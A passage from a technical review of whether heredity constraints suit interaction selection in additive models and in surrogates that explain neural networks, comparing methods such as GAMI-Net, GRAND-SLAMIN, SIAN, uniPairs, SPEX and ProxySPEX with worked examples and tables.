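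In Yang and colleagues' simulation, the explainable boosting machine kept all 100 curves and 20 pairs, the number of pairs they had set. Since the true process had only two interactions, at least 18 of the 20 pairs were spurious. The boosting machine's test error was 1.799, much higher than GAMI-Net's. Heredity cannot explain this gap, because GAMI-Net did almost as well without the heredity filter as with it. Unlike the boosting machine, GAMI-Net also prunes terms that do not improve held-out predictions and fits smooth functions instead of steps.

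Fitting main effects first can also make interactions harder to detect for a method that considers every pair, because the curves of correlated features fit part of the interaction. In the earlier example of a product of two correlated features, only 36 per cent of the product's variance would be left for the ranking to detect. GAMI-Lin-T, which Hu and colleagues propose, reduces this problem by alternating between the two stages until neither improves the fit.

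### Selecting curves and surfaces together

Ibrahim, Afriat and colleagues (2023), in *GRAND-SLAMIN’ Interpretable Additive Modeling with Structural Constraints*, avoid a separate main-effect stage. Their model, GRAND-SLAMIN, gives each curve a gate z_j and each surface a gate z_jk. A gate of 1 includes the term and a gate of 0 removes it. To impose heredity, they multiply each surface by a combination of gates:

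- No rule: z_jk
- Weak heredity: (z_j + z_k − z_j·z_k)·z_jk
- Strong heredity: z_j·z_k·z_jk

The weak combination equals 1 only if the surface's gate and at least one parent's gate are open. The strong combination requires all three gates to be open. During training, the gates can take values between 0 and 1, so the algorithm can adjust them gradually along with the curves and surfaces. An extra penalty pushes each gate to 0 or 1.

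Each open curve gate adds λ to the penalty and each open surface gate adds αλ, where α is at least 1. With α = 1, a pure interaction adds λ under no rule, 2λ under weak heredity and 3λ under strong heredity. The model can still include the interaction by opening the parents' gates and learning flat curves for them, which amounts to adding the parents. However, a parent's gate may close before the surface has learned the interaction. Once a gate reaches zero, its gradient is also zero, and the algorithm removes the term from further computation.

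Ibrahim and colleagues also counted the features that each version used on real data. Four of their data sets show how much the results varied:

| Data set | Available features | No rule | Weak heredity | Strong heredity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 95 | 95 | 60 | 7 |
| Madelon | 500 | 26 | 19 | 24 |
| Activity | 533 | 182 | 440 | 159 |
| Covertype | 54 | 34 | 54 | 54 |

Strong heredity greatly reduced the number of features on the bankruptcy data, but the AUC was 90.5 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent under weak heredity. On Covertype, however, both strong and weak heredity led to more features than no heredity constraint.

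Strong heredity more clearly improved stability. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the model several times on bicycle-hire data and purified the results. The main-effect curves varied least from run to run under this constraint, which makes them easier to trust. The comparison does not show whether the selected interactions were also more accurate.

### Heredity in the search for higher-order interactions

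Thirty features form 435 possible pairwise interactions and 4,060 three-way ones, and a neural additive model needs a separate small network for each one it includes. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) uses heredity to keep the search for interactions manageable. Its method, SIAN, trains an ordinary neural network, then measures the strength of single features in that network, followed by pairs, triples and larger sets. It measures a larger set only if enough of its subsets were strong, and in the paper's experiments the required share was one half.

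SIAN's use of heredity is safer than GAMI-Net's because it counts a feature's interactions, as well as its main effect, toward the feature's strength. Enouen and Liu prove that when features take the values −1 and +1 equally often, the strength of a set of features is the sum of the squared coefficients of every term that contains the set. If the network computes x1·x2, each feature has a strength of 1 even though its main effect is zero, so both pass the first step and the search goes on to measure the pair.

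By this measure, a pair can never be stronger than either of its features, so removing weak features cannot remove a strong pair. The idea resembles Hao and Zhang's definition of an important variable, which also takes the variable's interactions into account. The guarantee assumes exact measurements, but SIAN estimates the strengths from a limited number of inputs.

Enouen and Liu's results also show that including more interactions can make predictions worse. On household appliance energy-use data, the test error rose from 0.718 with main effects alone to 0.763 with pairs and 0.808 with triples, and an unrestricted network had an error of 0.945. On California house prices, however, the error fell from 0.378 with main effects alone to 0.302 with pairs and 0.278 with triples. How many interactions a model should include therefore depends on the data and can't be determined from heredity alone.

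### Testing every pair with its parents included

A more recent approach keeps the parents in the test but does not require them to have an effect. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, fits a small regression for each pair:

Y = a + b·x_j + c·x_k + d·x_j·x_k + error

The procedure tests whether d differs from zero for each pair. It then sorts the p-values, looks for a large gap between neighbouring ones, and keeps the pairs below the gap. The simpler version always keeps at least one pair, while a stricter version keeps none unless the gap is larger than chance would normally produce. A form of the lasso then selects from the main effects and the remaining pairs.

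One variant, uniPairs, selects main effects and interactions together and has no heredity rule. A two-stage variant fits the main effects first and can enforce strong or weak heredity, but does not by default. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* recommends the two-stage variant when the analyst expects main effects and heredity, and uniPairs otherwise. Both variants standardize the features before fitting. Converting a model back to the original scales usually gives interacting features linear terms even without a heredity rule, because of the algebra of shifts described earlier.

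The paper compares these methods with Sprinter and Glinternet. Sprinter fits main effects first, then searches all pairs for correlations with the residuals. Glinternet enforces strong heredity by grouping each interaction with its parents in the penalty, so selecting an interaction also selects both main effects. The simulations included processes that satisfied weak heredity, processes that violated it, and processes with only main effects or only interactions. The table shows averages over all of them.

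| Method | Heredity rule | Interactions selected | Share that were false | Share of true ones found | Test R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glinternet | strong | 6,158 | 71% | 49% | 0.35 |
| Sprinter | none | 20 | 91% | 6% | 0.34 |
| uniPairs, simpler cut-off | none | 4 | 60% | 20% | 0.30 |
| uniPairs, stricter cut-off | none | 5 | 20% | 19% | 0.30 |

Glinternet selected thousands of false interactions even though it enforced strong heredity. This is possible because the rule excludes few pairs when the model includes many main effects, and the largest simulations had 400 features and 79,800 pairs. The stricter version of uniPairs had no heredity rule and a much lower share of false interactions, but it missed about four-fifths of the true ones and predicted slightly less well.

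The same pattern appeared in real data on resistance to an HIV drug, with 1,005 samples and 69 common mutations. Both variants selected 24 main effects and the same four interactions. Over 50 random splits, they predicted slightly less accurately than Glinternet but gave smaller and more stable models.

Testing pairs one at a time can also produce spurious interactions when features are correlated. Suppose the features are jointly normal with variance 1, every two have a correlation of 0.5, and only one pair interacts. By the paper's formula, a pair that shares one feature with the true pair would have a coefficient 60 per cent as large as the true pair's, and a pair that shares none would have one 40 per cent as large. With enough data, every pair would look like an interaction. Heredity would not solve this, because the false pairs can have active parents too.

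Other recent work builds heredity into Bayesian priors. *Proximal R2 Priors for Structured Variance Allocation* (October 2026) gives each term a parameter that controls its share of the signal, and caps an interaction's parameter at the average of its parents'. *Inherited Local Shrinkage for Adaptive Functional Form Discovery* (November 2026) still uses the hierarchical lasso as a benchmark, but notes that the lasso is designed mainly for pairwise interactions.

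### What happens to a pure interaction

Suppose the outcome is the exclusive-or of two balanced features, plus noise. In GAMI-Net's first stage, the main-effect curves of both features come out nearly flat, so pruning removes them. The heredity filter then excludes the pair because neither main effect was kept. The four-quadrant model in the second stage could have fitted exclusive-or perfectly, but it never receives the pair. The third stage cannot recover the interaction because it retrains only the terms that the model has kept.

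The other methods treat the same interaction differently:

| Method | Treatment of a pure interaction |
|---|---|
| GAMI-Net, hierarchical stepwise | Excluded before any test, unless a parent enters by chance |
| Hierarchical lasso | Considered, at up to three times the usual penalty |
| GRAND-SLAMIN with strong heredity | Considered, at the added cost of two parent gates |
| Explainable boosting machine | Ranked on the residuals like any other pair |
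| SIAN | Measured, because its features count as strong |
| uniPairs | Tested directly, with its parents in the regression |

Joint fitting reduces the problem but does not remove it. When the true process had only interactions, the hierarchical lasso found fewer of them than the all-pairs lasso, because any main effects that guided its selection were spurious.

More data reduces the risk of false pairs but does not stop screening on main effects from discarding a pure interaction. The strongest of 4,950 chance correlations is typically about 0.37 with 100 samples and 0.04 with 10,000, so an analyst with the larger sample has much less need to shorten the list of candidate pairs. The estimated main effects of exclusive-or also move closer to zero as the sample grows, which makes screening even more likely to discard the pair.

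## Whether the reasons for heredity apply when the target is a neural network

There are four main arguments for heredity. It keeps a model's form from depending on the arbitrary choice of each variable's zero point, it matches what experimenters usually find, it helps avoid false interactions in small, noisy samples, and it may make models easier to read. All four arguments come from modelling data. An analyst explaining a network, by contrast, can run it on as many new inputs as time and computing power allow, and it normally gives the same output for the same input.

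### A network with a pure interaction

Suppose a network computes

g = 2·x1 + x2 + 1.5·x3·x4 + 0.5·x1·x3

where the features are independent and take the values −1 and +1 equally often. Each term contributes its squared coefficient to the variance, for a total of 4 + 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 7.5. Only x1 and x2 have main effects. The interaction x3·x4 therefore has no parent effects, and x1·x3 has one. The table shows what happens if an analyst finds the two main effects and then chooses pairs under different rules.

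| Rule | Terms in the surrogate | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Strong heredity, dropping interactions | x1, x2 | 0.67 |
| Weak heredity, dropping interactions | x1, x2, x1·x3 | 0.70 |
| No rule, best single pair | x1, x2, x3·x4 | 0.97 |
| Strong heredity, adding the parents of that pair | x1, x2, x3, x4, x3·x4 | 0.97 |
| No rule, both pairs | x1, x2, x3·x4, x1·x3 | 1.00 |

Weak heredity admits the smaller interaction and excludes one that accounts for nine times as much variance. Adding the excluded interaction's parent main effects does not reduce fidelity and only adds two flat curves to the surrogate.

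### Arbitrary zeros

The argument from invariance carries over to surrogates built from product terms. If the analyst recodes each feature as u = 0 or 1 instead of −1 or +1, the same network becomes

g = −1 + 3·u1 + 2·u2 − 4·u3 − 3·u4 + 6·u3·u4 + 2·u1·u3

Both products now have both linear terms, so a rule that checks coefficients would keep both interactions, whereas it would drop them under the original coding.

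An ordinary network has no preferred zero for its inputs, so it gives no basis for choosing one coding over another. Its first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, so changing the constants can cancel any shift of the inputs. So for networks too, arbitrary zeros are a reason to add an interaction's parents to a surrogate that uses products, but not a reason to drop the interaction. Purified curves and surfaces don't need the extra terms.

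### Testing an interaction directly

In the factorial experiments described earlier, only about 0.5 per cent of pairs without active parents interacted. An analyst who used that rate as a prior would initially doubt that x3 and x4 interact. Four queries to the network, with x1 and x2 held fixed, are enough to overcome any prior that doesn't rule out the interaction entirely. The second difference over x3 and x4 is 1.5 × 4 = 6, whereas it would be zero, apart from rounding error, if the network treated the two features additively.

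The prior also summarises physical and industrial processes rather than networks, and a network can contain feature combinations that the process behind its data lacks. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, an expanded version of their distillation paper that appeared in a journal in 2023, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) trained a network on 50,000 points from a purely additive formula. The network's error was 0.14, while an additive model fitted to the same data had an error of 0.02. The researchers attribute the difference to the way each layer mixes all the features. In the earlier version of the paper, additive surrogates of this network differed from its output by 0.07 to 0.08. This fits their explanation, though part of the gap could come from how the surrogates were fitted.

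A second difference describes the network at only one setting of the other features. If a network computes x3·x4·x5, the second difference over x3 and x4 is 4 when x5 = 1 and −4 when x5 = −1, which averages to zero. Averaging the squared differences as well keeps such interactions from canceling out. For features like these, which take the values 1 and −1, the mean second difference divided by 4 is the coefficient of the pair, and the mean square divided by 16 is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain the pair. If the pair's coefficient is zero but this sum is not, the two features interact only through larger groups, which a GA2M surrogate cannot show.

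The measured strength of an interaction also depends on the background, meaning which other features are present. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, across many architectures and tasks, pairwise interactions were strong when few or nearly all of the other features were present and weak in between. Masks that keep each of 100 features with probability one half usually leave between 40 and 60, which is in the weak range. Averaging over such masks can understate an interaction that matters on complete inputs, so an analyst interested in complete inputs should also test backgrounds with little or nothing masked.

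### False pairs from few queries

Chance correlations can occur even when the outputs are noise-free. Suppose the example network has 96 more inputs that it ignores. After fitting the curves for x1 and x2, the analyst uses 100 random queries to rank all 4,950 pairs by their correlation with what is left of the output. The pair x3·x4 stands out at about 0.95, but x1·x3 reaches only about 0.32, which is below the 0.37 that the best irrelevant pair would typically reach by chance.

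With noisy data, the analyst might have to stop at the first ranking. Here, adding x3·x4 to the surrogate leaves a remainder of exactly 0.5·x1·x3, and the correlation of that pair rises to 1. The analyst can also test any doubtful pair with four new queries. Heredity would protect against the false pairs in the first ranking, but it would also have excluded the strongest real pair.

Some outputs are noisy, such as the answers of a language model that samples its words. Kang and colleagues avoid this noise in their SPEX method by fixing the model's original answer and measuring how probable that answer remains when they mask parts of the input.

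### Interactions that the network learned from noise

A network's training data can contain noise even if the network's outputs do not. Suppose the true process is 2·x1 + x2 + 0.5·x1·x3, and the network also learned 1.5·x3·x4 from chance patterns in a small sample. The surrogate that satisfies weak heredity then matches the true process perfectly. It is an improvement as a replacement for the network, which is wrong by 1.5 on every input.

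A surrogate without x3·x4 fails as an explanation of the network because it leaves out the cause of all those errors. The interaction is spurious in a model of the data but not in a surrogate. Including it would let someone checking the network ask why x3 and x4 should matter together, and then correct the network.

Di Cecco makes such a correction by penalising squared second differences while training the network. On Californian house prices, a light penalty removed 91 per cent of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error from 0.370 to only 0.378. A much heavier penalty cut the interaction almost 8,000-fold and raised the error to 0.470. On some small data sets, a moderate penalty improved accuracy, so some of what those networks had learned was probably noise.

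The size of an interaction before this training did not reliably predict whether the network would keep it. An analyst therefore has to fit a new surrogate to the corrected network, because deleting surfaces from the old one can't predict how the corrected network behaves.

### Reading interactions from the weights

Someone with access to the network's weights can rank pairs without any queries. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights*, start from the fact that two features can interact only if both feed into a common hidden unit. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, scores a pair as follows:

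1. For each unit in the first hidden layer, take the smaller of the two features' absolute weights.
2. Multiply it by the unit's influence on the output, which comes from multiplying together the absolute weights of all later layers.
3. Add up the results for all the units.

A unit with weights of 2 on x3 and 0.5 on x4, and an influence of 3, adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the score. Because the smaller weight is used, a unit adds nothing if its weight on either feature is zero.

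Tsang and colleagues tested the method on ten artificial functions, where it separated true pairs from false ones with an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for a tree-based method that tests pairs individually and 0.70 for the hierarchical lasso. They attribute the lasso's low score to its reliance on quadratic terms, so the comparison is not evidence against heredity. The comparison also doesn't fully test how well the method detects the interactions a network has learned, because they judged the rankings against the formulas that generated the data. If a network had learned a false pair and the method found it, that counted as a mistake.

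Neural Interaction Detection can also report interactions that the network does not have. For example, a network might have two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If one receives x3 + x4, the other receives −x3 − x4, and the network subtracts the second from the first, the result is always x3 + x4, which is additive. The method still gives the pair a score of 2, because it uses absolute weights and so misses the cancellation. The second difference is correctly zero, so proposing pairs from the weights and confirming them with queries is safer.

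Tsang and colleagues also tried adding a separate small network for each feature alongside the main network, so that main effects need not pass through shared units. On one function this raised the AUC from 0.85 to nearly 1, because main effects no longer appeared as interactions in the main network. On another it lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70, because the small networks approximated a three-way interaction that looks much like a sum of single-feature curves. Like adding the parents, this design models main effects separately without excluding any pairs.

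Havrylenko and Heger (2023) applied the method to insurance claims in *Detection of interacting variables for generalized linear models via neural networks*. To find the most useful interaction missing from an insurer's existing model, they trained a network to improve on that model, ranked pairs of variables by the network's weights, and then fitted small regression models to the top candidates. They used weights because the usual query-based measures take too long on large insurance data sets.

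### From a hundred features to ten thousand

Tests of different pairs can share queries. For one background, the analyst needs to query the network once on the background itself, once with each feature changed alone, and once with each pair changed together.

| | 100 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 4,950 | 49,995,000 |
| Queries for one background | 5,051 | 50,005,001 |
| Queries for 20 backgrounds | 101,020 | about 1 billion |
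| Time for 20 backgrounds at 10,000 queries per second | 10 seconds | 28 hours |

With 100 features, there are only 4,950 pairs, so there is no need for a shortlist of pairs to test. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million. Testing them all is still manageable for a small network, but for a model that takes a second per query, it would take about a year and a half even with a single background input.

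Changing one input at a time can also narrow the search, without relying on main effects. In the example, x3 has no effect on average, but changing it alone changes the output at any particular background. If the network had 10,000 inputs and ignored all but these four, 10,001 queries would identify the four, and six more would test the pairs among them. Heredity would do worse here because it relies on average effects to identify the parents, and those averages are zero.

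This shortcut fails if most of the inputs have some small effect, as is common in trained networks. Heredity is then useful again for choosing which pairs to test first. If the analyst ranks 10,000 features by main effect and takes the top 100, strong heredity gives 4,950 pairs to start with, and weak heredity gives 994,950. When a test finds an interaction, the analyst can test other pairs that include its features. In the example, testing pairs that include x1 would reveal x1·x3, and testing pairs that include x3 would then reveal x3·x4. This search would still miss an isolated pure interaction, so the analyst should also test some pairs outside the list.

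*A Complete Decomposition of KL Error* (2024) builds a search of this kind for models of probability distributions. A group of features becomes a candidate once the search has selected enough of its subgroups with one fewer feature. The "semi-strong" setting allows one of these subgroups to be missing, so a triple needs two of its three pairs. This rule limits what the search tries next, and any term it selects opens up new candidates.

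SPEX finds interactions without listing the pairs or assuming heredity. It assumes instead that only a few Fourier coefficients are large. Each of three sets of masks sorts all possible interactions into 256 groups and measures the sum of the coefficients in each group. When a group contains only one large coefficient, further masks identify its interaction, using the same mathematics that corrects errors in transmitted messages. SPEX then uses the coefficients it has found to separate those in groups with more than one large coefficient. By Kang and colleagues' formula, with the logarithm taken to base 2, 1,000 words require about 38,000 queries, although they form 499,500 pairs. A successor, ProxySPEX, does use hierarchy among interactions.

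Fewer queries can be enough for small problems. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, used SPEX to find interactions in TabPFN, a large pretrained network for tabular data. With 100 queries, 60 per cent of the eight interactions they selected matched those found with 500, and with 200 queries 82 per cent did. Agreement fell to 75 per cent at 400, so the lists were not completely stable. Their data sets had fewer than ten features, and therefore at most 36 pairs, so the results are weak evidence about larger searches.

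Access to a network's weights may matter less for writing a surrogate than one would expect. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates for clinical models that it could only query. The surrogates for two networks reached a mean R² of 0.947, compared with 0.951 when the language model could also inspect the weights.

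### Queries far from the data

Changing one feature at a time can produce unrealistic inputs, on which, as noted earlier, networks can behave erratically. In the bicycle data that Tan and colleagues used, the temperature and the "feeling" temperature have a correlation of 0.988, so raising one by ten degrees without the other describes weather that does not appear in the training data. A large second difference at such a point is a property of the network, but it may be irrelevant to the predictions that people rely on.

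To describe everyday behaviour, the analyst should use only backgrounds for which all four inputs resemble real data, and report a pair as untestable if there are too few. Inputs that don't resemble real data are worth including when the aim is to find out how the network might fail in new conditions. *SAILS* (2026), a method that fits additive models to a network's local effects and sorts interactions by their form, also becomes less reliable when features are strongly correlated or interact in larger groups.

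Heredity does not solve this problem, because correlation between features also makes their parent main effects hard to separate. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of hires in the data wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18, then trained a new network and fitted a surrogate. The expected bump appeared in the curve for temperature, and also in the curve for "feeling" temperature. A feature can therefore gain a main effect from a correlated feature, either in the network or in the surrogate.

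### What pairs add to distilled surrogates

Tan and colleagues also compared additive surrogates with and without pairwise surfaces. The table shows how well the surrogates and the networks predicted the actual outcomes. Lower error and higher AUC are better.

| Data set | Curves only | Curves and pairs | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hire, error | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Loans, error | 2.35 | 2.13 | 1.91 |
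| Pneumonia, AUC (%) | 82.24 | 82.23 | 82.18 |
| Credit risk, AUC (%) | 79.42 | 79.44 | 79.37 |

Adding feature pairs removed almost two-thirds of the gap between surrogate and network on the bicycle data and made no real difference on the two medical and credit data sets. All these surrogates keep every single-feature curve, so a heredity constraint would exclude no pairs. The number of pairs a surrogate needs depends on the network, although these figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the network.

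*midr* (2025) describes software that optimises fidelity directly. It fits all the main effects and pairwise terms together to minimise 1 − R², the share of variation in the network's output that they leave unexplained.

Jia and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier additive models, use TabPFN only to choose the interactions, then train an explainable boosting machine on the original data. Across 79 data sets, these interactions gave better predictions on average than those chosen by the usual four-quadrant ranking. The search has no heredity rule, but the boosting machine includes all the parent curves anyway. Because the final model replaces TabPFN, it gives only indirect evidence of what TabPFN computes.

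### Is a surrogate with parents easier to read?

Adding the parents can make the surrogate easier to read. If the surrogate for the example shows the surface for x3 and x4 but no curves for them, the reader can't tell whether their main effects are zero or the analyst left them out. Two flat curves would show that the effects are zero, but they also take up space, which matters if the reader will look at only a few plots. The next table gives the best possible R² for the example network when each curve and purified surface counts as one plot and the analyst adds whatever parents the rule requires.

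| Plots allowed | No rule | Weak heredity | Strong heredity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Strong heredity requires two extra plots here. A sentence under the heat map saying that neither feature has an effect on average would give the reader the same information in less space.

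No user study appears to have compared surrogates that show an interaction's parent curves with surrogates that omit them, or surrogates that keep an interaction without parents with surrogates that drop it. The nearest evidence comes from a comparison of other choices, in which Tan and colleagues gave 50 people with some training in machine learning one of several explanations of the bicycle network. Of those who saw five additive curves, 45 per cent ranked all five features correctly, while none of those who saw a decision tree did. People took 11.7 minutes on average with five curves and 7.2 with two. Extra curves take time to read, though the groups were small and the five-feature version included harder questions.

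The study also shows how a readable surrogate can mislead. Forty-two per cent of the people given five curves described a rise in demand at rush hour, which Tan and colleagues counted as a success. But the network predicts those peaks only for working days. The surrogate had one curve for the hour and no surface for hour and working day, so readers could not have learned from it that their description was wrong for weekends. Dropping an interaction to simplify a surrogate carries the same risk.

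*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) criticizes heat maps because the surfaces they show spread a feature's effect over several plots. In its bicycle example, a reader has to combine one curve and seven surfaces to work out the effect of the hour. The paper proposes conditional curves instead, such as one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off. In a study, 25 participants used both formats and answered more accurately with these curves than with heat maps.

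Conditional curves also make it less important to include an interaction's parents. In the example, ignoring the small interaction with x1, the plot for x3 would contain one line for x4 = 1, which rises by 3, and another for x4 = −1, which falls by 3. The reader can see that x3 matters and that its effects cancel on average, without a separate flat curve.

*BAM* (Koike, 2026) removes the single-feature curves and uses only a sum of two-feature surfaces. Each surface is a single smooth peak or valley, because Koike considers the irregular surfaces of most GA2M models too complex to check against expert knowledge. On bicycle data, a model with 15 of these surfaces had an error of 66, compared with 100 for a boosting machine with only curves and 49 for one with curves and pairs. As written, the model violates heredity in every pair, but purification would recover the parent curves.

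Interactions also make formal explanations harder to compute. Refaeli and Elboher (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study minimal sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction. Finding these sets is more tractable for additive networks, but they prove that it can take exponential time in the worst case when a network has interactions, even among small groups of features. Flat parent curves leave the function unchanged, so they don't affect this difficulty. Dropping the interactions would make the sets easier to compute, but the guarantees would then apply to the surrogate, not the network.

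## Whether the interactions of trained networks follow heredity

Heredity is a useful guide to which pairs to test first only if a network's interactions usually have parent main effects. Few people have measured whether they do, and the main figures come from a group that built a faster search on the assumption that they do.

### A search that relies on hierarchy

With 100 features, SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions of up to five features, which is expensive for a large language model. ProxySPEX, its successor, usually needs about a tenth as many for the same fidelity. It works as follows:

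1. Mask random subsets of the input's words and record the model's output for each masked version.
2. Fit boosted decision trees that predict the output from which words are present.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest, typically about 200.
4. Refit those coefficients to the recorded outputs if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

The third step needs no further queries because the algorithm computes the coefficients from the structure of each tree. At each split, it takes half the sum of the two branches' coefficients for terms without the split word, and half their difference for terms with it. For example, a tree that predicts 1 only if words 1 and 2 are both present can split first on word 1 and then, if that word is present, on word 2. The lower split gives 1/2 for the constant and −1/2 for word 2. The upper split turns these into 1/4 for the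 constant, −1/4 for each word and 1/4 for the pair, which are the Fourier coefficients of AND.

Butler and colleagues chose trees because the algorithm that builds them is greedy. If the function is x1 + x1·x2, with balanced features of −1 and +1, splitting on x1 removes half the variance, and splitting each branch on x2 removes the rest. With x1·x2 alone, the first split on x1 removes nothing, so in a 300-word review either word in the interaction looks no better than the 298 irrelevant ones. Trees therefore find an interaction more easily if at least one of its features has a main effect.

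ProxySPEX reduces running time less than it reduces the number of queries, because fitting the trees also takes time. It was about three times as fast as SPEX on a small sentiment model and about five times as fast on a larger model that matches images with captions.

### Three measures of hierarchy

To check the assumption, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until its surrogates had an R² above 0.9. Using SPEX avoided circular reasoning, since it does not favour interactions with parents. They then took the k largest Fourier coefficients for each input and calculated three rates:

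- The **direct subset rate** removes one feature at a time from each term and records how often the smaller term is also among the k largest.
- The **staircase rate** is the share of terms that one can build up from the constant by adding one feature at a time, with every intermediate term among the k largest.
- The **strong hierarchy rate** is the share of terms whose subsets are all among the k largest.

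For example, suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the constant, feature 1, feature 2 and the pair of features 1 and 3. Only one of the pair's two parents, feature 1, is in this set, so the pair scores one half and the direct subset rate is 3.5/4 = 0.875. The staircase rate is 1, because the pair can be reached by adding feature 3 to feature 1. The strong hierarchy rate is 0.75, because feature 3 is missing as a term of its own.

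The next table gives the score of a single pair, provided the constant is among the terms.

| Parents among the k largest | Direct subset | Staircase | Strong hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For pairs, the staircase rate measures weak heredity and the strong hierarchy rate measures strong heredity. The direct subset rate for pairs is the average of these two rates, so it adds information only for larger interactions.

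On both tasks, the direct subset rate stayed above 80 per cent and the staircase rate was close to 100 per cent. The strong hierarchy rate fell somewhat as k grew, so the weaker interactions more often lacked a parent. As in the experiments described earlier, weak heredity held more often than strong heredity.

### How much the rates show about pairs

All three measures count single features along with interactions, and a single feature passes automatically if the constant is among the terms. Suppose the 100 largest terms are the constant, 79 single features, and 20 pairs that contain none of those 79 features. Every pair violates both forms of heredity, but the direct subset rate is still (1 + 79)/100 = 0.80.

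If interactions make up a share s of the terms and a share r of all terms pass, the share of interactions that pass is 1 − (1 − r)/s. The table shows how much that share depends on s.

| Staircase or strong hierarchy rate, all terms | 20% are interactions | 50% are interactions | 80% are interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 80% | 88% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 96% | 98% |

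A staircase rate near 100 per cent is therefore good evidence for weak heredity unless there are very few interactions. The direct subset rate of 80 per cent is much weaker evidence on its own. Counting only the pairs, grouped by whether they have zero, one or two parents, would have been more informative.

Some pairs would have parents by chance. If 79 of a review's 300 words have main effects among the kept terms, 46 per cent of random pairs have at least one parent (weak heredity) and 7 per cent have both (strong heredity). The captioned images had only 60 to 85 features each, counting image patches and words. If 60 of 70 features have main effects, 98 per cent of random pairs have at least one parent and 73 per cent have both. A high rate of heredity is therefore more surprising for the reviews than for the images.

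The Fourier basis also favours hierarchy for AND functions, because their interactions have parents there but not in the Möbius basis. If a model responds to a three-word phrase only when all three words are present, all eight Fourier coefficients have a size of 1/8, so the strong hierarchy rate is 100 per cent. The high rates help predict how well a search in the Fourier basis will work, but they don't show that the model responds to individual words when the rest of the text is masked.

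The measurements cover only two models, DistilBERT for the reviews and CLIP for the images, both small by current standards. Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to explain answers from Llama models, where it had higher fidelity than a surrogate with only single-word effects. This shows that interactions matter in those models too, but not how many interactions have parents.

### What the search can miss

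Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on an artificial function without hierarchy. They drew ten random sets of five features and gave each a random coefficient, with no terms for smaller subsets. ProxySPEX's trees did poorly on this function, although they far outperformed other proxies on a second function that also included terms for all the subsets. The first function is an extreme case, since a five-way interaction without lower-order terms is much harder to find than a pairwise interaction without main effects.

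An analyst can detect a large failure by comparing the trees' predictions with the model's outputs on new masks. A small failure is harder to notice because a surrogate that omits a pure interaction accounting for 3 per cent of the variance can still reach an R² of 0.97.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, point out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, uses the fact that

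interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in (model − trees)

ProxySHAP computes the first term on the right exactly and estimates the second from the recorded outputs, so an interaction that the trees missed can still appear in the correction. Across 54 data sets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX.

The correction is noisy when there are many features. For pairs among n features, the upper bound on its variance grows in proportion to n divided by the number of queries, and for triples in proportion to n². Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or for larger problems with very many queries. An isolated pure interaction in a 300-word review could therefore still go unnoticed.

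*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o mini was right only 8 per cent of the time on a version of the trolley problem with an obvious answer. Replacing "trolley" with a synonym made little difference, so an analyst who looked only at that effect would have had little reason to investigate the word further. SPEX found a strong interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four with synonyms almost eliminated the errors. The article does not list the smaller terms, so the case doesn't show whether the interaction had parents.

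### Why training might favour hierarchy

Training itself could explain why a network's interactions tend to have parents. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions such as

x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 + …

where each term adds one feature to the term before it. In general, their staircase property requires that removing some feature from each interaction leaves another term of the function. For a pair, this is weak heredity.

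In an experiment with 30 inputs, a five-layer network learned the staircase function up to the product of ten features almost perfectly, picking up the terms with fewer features first. The same network learned nothing useful when the target was the ten-feature product alone. There is also a proof that a network can learn, in polynomial time, any function that has the staircase property and few terms, although the proof uses a special layer-by-layer training procedure.

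A simplified calculation shows why the first terms help. Suppose the features are independent and balanced, and consider a hidden unit whose weights w_i are still small. Gradient descent then changes each weight at a rate of roughly

A·(main-effect coefficient of i) + B·Σ_j w_j·(coefficient of the pair i, j)

where A and B depend on the unit. For x1 + x1·x2, the weight on x1 starts growing at once because x1 has a main effect. The weight on x2 has no such push, but it grows as soon as the weight on x1 is large enough. For x1·x2 alone, each weight has to wait for the other.

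Suppose A and B are both 1 and both weights start at 0.01, a typical size for a network with 10,000 inputs. After one unit of time, the weight on x2 is about 0.57 for the first function and 0.03 for the second. For the second function, that weight takes about four units of time to reach 0.57. With a million inputs, the starting weights would be about 0.001, and it would take about six.

### A looser condition than weak heredity

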